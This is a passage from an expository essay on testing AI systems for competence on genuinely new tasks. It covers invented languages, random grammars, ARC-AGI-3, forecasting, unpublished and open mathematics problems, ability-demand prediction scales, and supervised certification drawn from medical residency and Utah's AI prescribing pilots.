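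Withholding a kind of task from training has become harder because developers now tune general-purpose models on as many kinds of task as they can collect, and leaving one out would make the product worse. Outsiders can't remove anything from a finished model. Researchers could still run the experiment on a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. But to withhold a task from every stage of training, they would have to find all the text that teaches it, and ordinary searches for overlapping text missed nearly all the equivalent problems in Olmo 3's data.

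### Invented languages and random grammars

A tester who can't remove a task from the training data can make up a new one. Zimmerman and colleagues described their fictional languages to the models in plain English and gave no examples of correct output, so they had nothing to imitate. The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction tuning, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

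One experiment used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In the first condition, the model wrote an English story without seeing the list. In the second, the prompt included the list but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the third, the list supplied the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write its story in that language. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs in the output was zero in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 56.6% in the third. The list was the same in the last two conditions, so GPT-4o was following the instructions for using the list, not just repeating pairs it had seen. The Llama model showed no reliable difference between those two conditions.

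The models also had to translate sentences using unfamiliar rules for vocabulary and word order. On the easier task, all five set-ups came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and some produced it exactly. On the harder task, whose answers shared no characters with the prompt, only some set-ups came closer than random strings or produced the exact answer.

These results address whether models can follow rules they have not seen applied. They would not support a certificate of competence, because coming closer than a random string is a very low standard. Zimmerman and colleagues say they set out to show that the ability exists, not how reliable it is.

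Randomly generated items are more certain to be new. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate grammars and asked models whether each grammar could produce a given string. A tiny grammar might contain these rules: S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72".

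The number of possible grammars grows very quickly with the number of symbols and rules. With ten symbols like A and B, plus the starting symbol S, there are 11 × 10 × 10, or 1,100, possible rules of the form "S becomes A B". There are over 10⁴² ways to choose 20 of them. Even if we treat grammars that differ only in their symbols' names as the same, more than 10³⁵ remain, so a model's training data is very unlikely to include any particular one.

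Checking a string against a grammar, the task in RELIC, is a standard exercise in computer science, and textbooks describe methods that always work. RELIC therefore tests whether a model can apply a known procedure to rules it has never seen.

Petty and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, so their scores are now out of date. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 70.4% where guessing would give 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about the level of guessing as grammars approached 500 rules. The small grammars were random too, so the failures on large ones came mainly from their size. With a standard method, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string of 20 symbols takes about eight times as much work as one of 10. But the models' written reasoning peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length, then became shorter as the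 strings grew. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they found that models had stopped applying the rules and started guessing.

Petty and colleagues also trained two small models on RELIC questions and answers, without worked steps, and found no significant improvement. This suggests that the models' low scores weren't due to an unfamiliar format. Testing stronger models would require a harder version of the test, because most of its incorrect strings are random and look nothing like correct ones. The team provides a program for this, which makes incorrect strings by slightly changing correct ones.

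### ARC-AGI

The best-known invented tasks come from ARC-AGI, a series that François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles the organisers keep private.

That protected the individual puzzles but not the kind of task. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions, and train on those that work, millions of times. The designers believe this has happened with leading models, on purpose or not, and the colour code in Gemini's reasoning is part of their evidence. For a model trained this way, new private puzzles are still a familiar kind of task.

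In the third version, which the designers previewed publicly in July 2025 and released in full in March 2026, the solver instead plays games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, using a few keys or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing video games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition and are shared with very few people. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones.

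The score depends on how few actions the solver needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a small bonus for beating the person. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

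The designers describe the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person may not complete them all.

ARC Prize, the foundation's public name, lists these scores for 2026:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
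| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%. The best model in March scored far below that, and eight months later the test was solved.

Part of the improvement depends on the *harness*, the software that passes moves and messages between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* notes that commercial developers tailor their harnesses to each model, so the higher score may better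 indicate how the model performs in a product. A certificate should name the harness, whichever score it reports.

With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. However, the model could reason at length between moves, and this reasoning doesn't count as an action.

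The scores on the private games are good evidence that the best models can work out unfamiliar rules and goals by experiment, at least in this format. But the format has been public since the preview, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of generated games, as the designers believe happened with the earlier puzzles. Developers had less time to do this for the models that scored below 1%, but those models were also weaker in general, so comparing them with the newer ones can't separate the effect of practice from that of general ability. A tester could separate the two by using games in a format that no developer has seen.

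Leaks are a smaller concern but hard to rule out, because the private games, like the GSM1k problems, must be sent to the developers' servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the games, and compares public and private scores for signs of a leak. This check stops working once a model scores close to 100% on both. ARC Prize's documents are also inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder.

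A model that does well on one invented task may do poorly on another. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the grid puzzles in the first and second versions of ARC-AGI, but only 2.55% on the third version.

### Forecasting

The answers to questions about the future can't be in a model's training data, because nobody knows them when the model responds. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and programs estimate the probabilities of coming events. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had just taken the top two places in one of these contests, the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

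Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a side that gave probability *p* to what happened leads a side that gave *q* by 100 ln(*p*/*q*) points. If the other side gave 50%, a lead of 20 points is like giving 61%, and a lead of 0.26 points is like giving 50.1%.

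Forecasting questions have new answers but are usually a familiar kind of task. A model has read about thousands of elections and interest-rate decisions, and about how often governments miss their deadlines. A good forecasting record is therefore strong evidence of skill on such questions and weaker evidence about unfamiliar work. Building such a record also takes time. If events to which a model gives a 70% chance really happen 60% of the time, a tester needs about 80 such forecasts before the gap exceeds the usual margin of error, and more if one event decides several questions at once. Testing on last year's questions would be quicker, but the model might have seen the outcomes in training or might find them on the web.

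### Unpublished and open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can test a model on results they have proved but not published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. They posted encrypted proofs and revealed them about a week later, so anyone could attempt the questions before the answers were available to look up.

OpenAI judged that its model had probably solved five of the ten questions. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, solved six according to most of the experts consulted, and gave no answer to the other four. With so few questions, six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. Both systems are now well out of date, but the design is still useful because the number of questions was fixed in advance, so everyone can see the failures as well as the successes.

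Even here, it was hard to ensure novelty. The mathematicians later learned that a sketch of one proof had been on a team member's website, and that a nearly identical version of another already existed. The answers were also hard to mark. OpenAI at first believed it had solved a sixth problem, but withdrew the claim after outside mathematicians examined the proof.

The number of attempts at each question also matters. For some questions, people at OpenAI chose the best of several attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a correct proof each time, and an expert can always recognise one, the model and expert together will produce a correct proof from ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. A user who asks once and can't check the proof will get a correct one 20% of the time.

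An open problem is a stronger test, because no proof exists to copy. One example was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in the theory of quantum computing. It implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof had passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and that human experts had understood it.

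The system can't have found this proof in its training data. It may have drawn on many published techniques, as mathematicians do, but no one had combined them into this proof before. This argument holds only if the problem was really open. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about.

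A single success shows that a system can solve a problem of this kind, but not how often. If the system solved one of ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. If it solved one of 1,000, the upper limit is below 0.6%. Companies have much more reason to announce a famous proof than to list the problems their systems failed to solve. To estimate a success rate, a tester needs to list the problems before the first attempt, as *First Proof* did, and record the result for every one. Lean makes the marking much more reliable if someone has checked that the formal statement matches the original problem.

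### Predicting success from measured abilities

Because nobody can test a model on every new kind of task in advance, another approach is to measure what a task requires and what the model can do, and predict the result from the two. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, called ADeLe.

They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question makes. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover the amount of work involved and how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

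In the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that a group of 10 to the power *L* people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a question at level *L*. By the rule of three, this means about 3 in 100 people can answer at level 2 and about 3 in 10,000 at level 4.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on. The researchers tested 15 models on the questions. To measure an ability at level 3, for instance, they used questions rated 3 on that ability's scale and no higher than 3 on any other, so that failures were less likely to have another cause. They fitted a falling curve to each model's success rates across the levels, and defined the model's ability as roughly the level at which it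 succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1 in applied science, 2 in quantitative reasoning, 4 in reading and 2 in spatial reasoning. A short but difficult number puzzle demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough ability on three of the scales, but falls two levels short in quantitative reasoning, so the prediction is failure. If its success rate on that scale follows the curve

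*P* = 1 / [1 + e^(1.5(*d* − *a*))]

where *d* is the demand, *a* is the ability and 1.5 is an invented value for the steepness, its chance is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. An easier puzzle with a quantitative demand of 1 would raise this to about 82%. The comparison also identifies the weakness, which an average score would not.

The researchers made their main predictions with a statistical program trained on the 19 ratings and on which questions each model had got right. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. The table shows AUROC, which is the chance that a program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

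| Basis of prediction | New questions from the same tasks | Tasks left out of fitting | Whole benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged word meanings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings worsened the least when the tasks were new. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about four points even on benchmarks left out of fitting. A tester could therefore estimate a model's average on a new benchmark fairly well. Predictions for single questions are much less dependable, since a score of 0.747 means the program ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order.

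Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models like GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new questions from the same tasks. Accuracy and AUROC are not interchangeable. OpenAI's o1 got 84.3% of all the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would be 84.3% accurate for o1 but have an AUROC of only 0.5. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.852 on tasks left out of fitting and 0.826 when whole benchmarks were left out.

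The researchers left these tasks out only when fitting the prediction program, so the models may have trained on them. The experiment shows that demand ratings carry over to tasks the program wasn't fitted on, but not that they would predict how a model handles a kind of task absent from its own training. To test that, someone would have to rate the demands of invented tasks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, and publish the predictions before running the models.

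The method should fail when a task needs an ability that has no scale, and the first version has no scales for navigation or for acting over many steps. It is also unreliable for combinations of demands that the original questions hardly cover. Very capable models are especially hard to assess because they fail too few questions to show where their abilities end. This may be why o1's AUROC fell to 0.710 on benchmarks left out of fitting. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so testers would need many more questions above level 5. The predictions also lack the kind of guarantee that Wu and colleagues proved for overlapping environments, where the tester knows how common each item is.

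Altered riddles should cause trouble for a different reason. The question about two fathers, two sons and four fish demands very little reasoning or knowledge, so its ratings predict success. It also resembles a riddle that has circulated for decades, so a rater could easily mark it as common, which would raise the predicted chance of success further. But that resemblance leads models to the wrong answer. To predict such failures, a tester would need another scale that measures how closely a question resembles a famous one with a different answer.

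## Supervised practice as a test of competence

Professions rarely rely on test results alone to predict how someone will do the job. Doctors and electricians must work under experienced colleagues for months or years before they may work independently. During that time they face the problems that come up on the job, including kinds that no examiner thought of. Since late 2025, Utah has applied the same idea to AI systems that handle prescriptions.

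### From knowing to doing

In 1990, the medical educator George Miller divided clinical competence into four levels. A doctor who *knows* has learned the facts about a disease such as asthma. One who *knows how* can work out from a written case what treatment the patient needs. One who *shows how* can examine and treat an actor playing the patient while an examiner watches. The top level, *does*, is what the doctor does with real patients in everyday practice. Written examinations test the first two levels, and examinations with actors test the third. Neither tests the fourth, because a doctor who takes a careful history from an actor may still skip questions when the waiting room is full.

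Residency comes closest to the top level. Residents provide much of the daily patient care while still in training, as van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues noted in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012). But they know supervisors are judging them, so they may be more careful than they will be later.

Supervisors relax their control one task at a time. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate called the decisions to do so *entrustment decisions*. In his scheme, a trainee first only observes a task, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. The same resident may treat pneumonia alone and still need a supervisor in the room when putting a tube into a large vein. This fits with case specificity, since success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Supervisors also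 consider whether the trainee knows when to ask for help, because no training can cover every case.

### How well supervisors' judgements predict later work

American residency programmes rate trainees on scales called Milestones. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* compared 9,340 physicians' final-year ratings for professionalism and communication with the patient complaints they received in their first year after training. The lowest-rated physicians, fewer than 10% of the total, were about 1.2 times as likely as the others to be in the group with the most complaints. If 10% of the others were in that group, about 12% of the lowest-rated would be, which is too small a difference to predict much about one person.

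*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that the same two ratings were associated with patients' answers to every question about how their doctor behaved and communicated. The evidence on clinical results is less consistent. Kendrick and colleagues found no association between general surgeons' combined ratings and later complications, while *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* reports that ratings predict surgeons' early outcomes.

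These studies share a limitation with research on licensing examinations, because they include only people whom supervisors allowed to finish. A supervisor's main contribution may be to hold back a few trainees who would have done badly, and these studies can't measure that.

### Real problems, slow evidence

Supervised use leaves the tester less to argue in the step that Kane called extrapolation. The tester must still argue that future work will resemble the work so far and that the candidate will behave the same way without a supervisor, but not that an imitation of the work resembles real work.

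But the tester can't choose which cases come up. If a dangerous combination of conditions occurs in one patient in 1,000, there is a 55% chance that none of the first 600 patients will have it, whereas a written test can include it deliberately. Feedback may also come late. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so a physician who approves a prescription can judge whether it is reasonable but not whether it will help.

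### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Rules called *hard stops* block a prescription or refer the patient to a doctor if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drug.

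ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can select only from treatments approved in advance. Neither the article nor the state's FAQ names the underlying model, so it may or may not be a language model. The pilot is therefore useful here as an example of a test design, not as evidence about what language models can do.

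The two sources also describe the stages differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Second | The AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review decisions weekly, after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" |
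| Third | A physician reviews a weekly sample | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions monthly, and every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The terms that bind Nolla come from its own proposal, which is part of the contract it signed with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). All the parties must sign any change to the proposal.

The contract also specifies that it is not an endorsement or approval by the state. Utah is temporarily allowing a use of AI in order to study it, so even a company that completes every stage has permission for that use but has not been certified as competent.

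### What a clean record would establish

By the rule of three, if the system makes no serious errors in 100 cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious errors is about 3%. With none in 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6%. If the 500 patients in the second stage include the first 100, that stage adds only 400 cases, which alone would give a limit of 0.75% if none had a serious error. The company could combine them with the first 100 only if it had not changed the system in between.

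These limits assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share *s* of them, the limit after *n* clean cases is about 3/(*ns*). With reviewers who catch half the errors, the limit is 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. A second reviewer who caught half independently of the first would raise the share to three quarters and lower the limits to 4% and 0.8%. The improvement would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors, as two physicians looking at the same blurred photograph may well do.

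A company could measure *s* by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones in the first stage, when a physician still has to approve each prescription. It would have to intercept any that the physicians approved. If they caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the limit after 100 clean cases would be just under 4%, though 20 is a small sample for estimating *s*. Having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would also help, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions.

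The 95% agreement that the state requires does not measure how often a system makes serious errors. Five disagreements in 100 might all concern the strength of a cream, or one might concern a skin cancer that the system mistook for a harmless spot. Some weaker systems can also pass by luck. A system that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in a sample of 100. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases.

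That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore asks companies, in its applicant guide *Regulatory Relief Process*, to publish both rates every quarter.

The scoring must also account for referrals, because a system that refers most patients to a doctor has few chances to make a mistake. If it refers 60 of its first 100 patients and prescribes correctly for the other 40, the upper limit on its error rate when it prescribes is about 7%, not 3%.

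The same applies to hard stops. If only 20 of several hundred patients should trigger one, the system could catch all 20 and still miss up to 14% of such patients in future. Real cases arrive too slowly, so testers can create more with changed-answer variants. For example, a tester can take the record of a woman whom the system treated correctly, add that she is breastfeeding, and check that the system now refers her to a doctor. Utah prefers companies to provide a test version of the product that its reviewers can probe in this way, according to its guide. Outside auditors also stress-test the safeguards, according to its FAQ.

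### Counting each kind of case

Another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why the total number of cases is not enough. Originally, the AI could move beyond full review after renewing 250 prescriptions in total. If those had been spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, a clean record would have supported an upper limit of about 11% on the error rate for each group. Under the revised terms, each group must reach 250 prescriptions separately, so a clean record would support a limit of about 1.2%. The state also stopped the AI from renewing butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

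The change did not address every objection. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing a prescription may stay on an outdated treatment for years. If they are right, agreement between the reviewer and the AI may be the wrong measure, since both might approve a drug the patient no longer needs. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that a clinician was still authorising every request.

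The standard such systems should meet is also unclear. At the summit Tanner covered, Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said nobody yet knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. An upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of serious errors allows up to 600 in 100,000 patients. That might be acceptable if a serious error means a badly irritated face, but not if it means a dangerous heart rhythm.

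### Sampling after release

Once physicians check only a sample, they may take a long time to notice that the system has become worse. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients a month, physicians audit 10% of them, and a new fault causes a serious error with one patient in 100. The first month's audit has a 63% chance of including such an error. After three months the chance reaches 95%, but by then the fault has caused serious errors with about 30 patients.

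Patients and pharmacists may notice some errors sooner. Companies in Utah's care pathway pilots, which include Nolla's, must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a similar rule for all clinical AI. They define five levels of autonomy, assigned separately for each task, and would reduce or suspend a system's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Hospitals similarly return a resident to direct supervision after a serious mistake.

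Utah is also considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law that the state published on 24 November. Under the draft, a check would not count as "meaningful review" if it covered only a sample, came after a decision had reached the patient, or was done by a clinician with too little time. A system in the second or third stage of Nolla's pilot would therefore count as acting without meaningful review, and could operate only under a special agreement with the state.

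### When to reopen the certificate

Professional certificates must usually be renewed on fixed dates, because people forget things and their fields change. A model does not forget, but its developer can replace it overnight, so the renewal of its certificate should depend mainly on events such as a replacement. Some professional permissions already work this way. An airline pilot with thousands of hours on one type of airliner, for example, must train and pass a check before flying a very different one.

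A changed task needs the most new evidence. If Nolla wanted to add oral antibiotics, its record with creams would be little evidence of whether the system could spot dangerous interactions with other drugs, so it should start again with full review. Its contract forbids using the permission for services outside the proposal. With a new group of patients, the system may need to restart at the first stage only for that group. Rosacea, which can look like acne, is more common in middle age, so a good record with people in their twenties is weak evidence about people in their fifties. The mix of patients can also shift without anyone intending it, which is a reason to keep some fixed dates. Utah's agreements expire after 12 months, and the state may extend them twice.

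A new model version is harder to notice from outside. The draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they use and on which patients. These records would show when the version changed, but someone would still have to decide how much retesting the change requires.

Testers can do part of that retesting much faster than a board could re-examine a doctor, by giving the new version the stored cases of earlier patients. If it made the same decision as the old version in all 500 cases, they could be 95% confident that the two differ in less than about 0.6% of similar cases. If it differed in 15, physicians would need to review only those 15 to see whether the changes were improvements. This works only if the developer has kept the stored cases out of the new version's training data. The developer has a good reason to include them, because cases that physicians have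 already checked are valuable for training.
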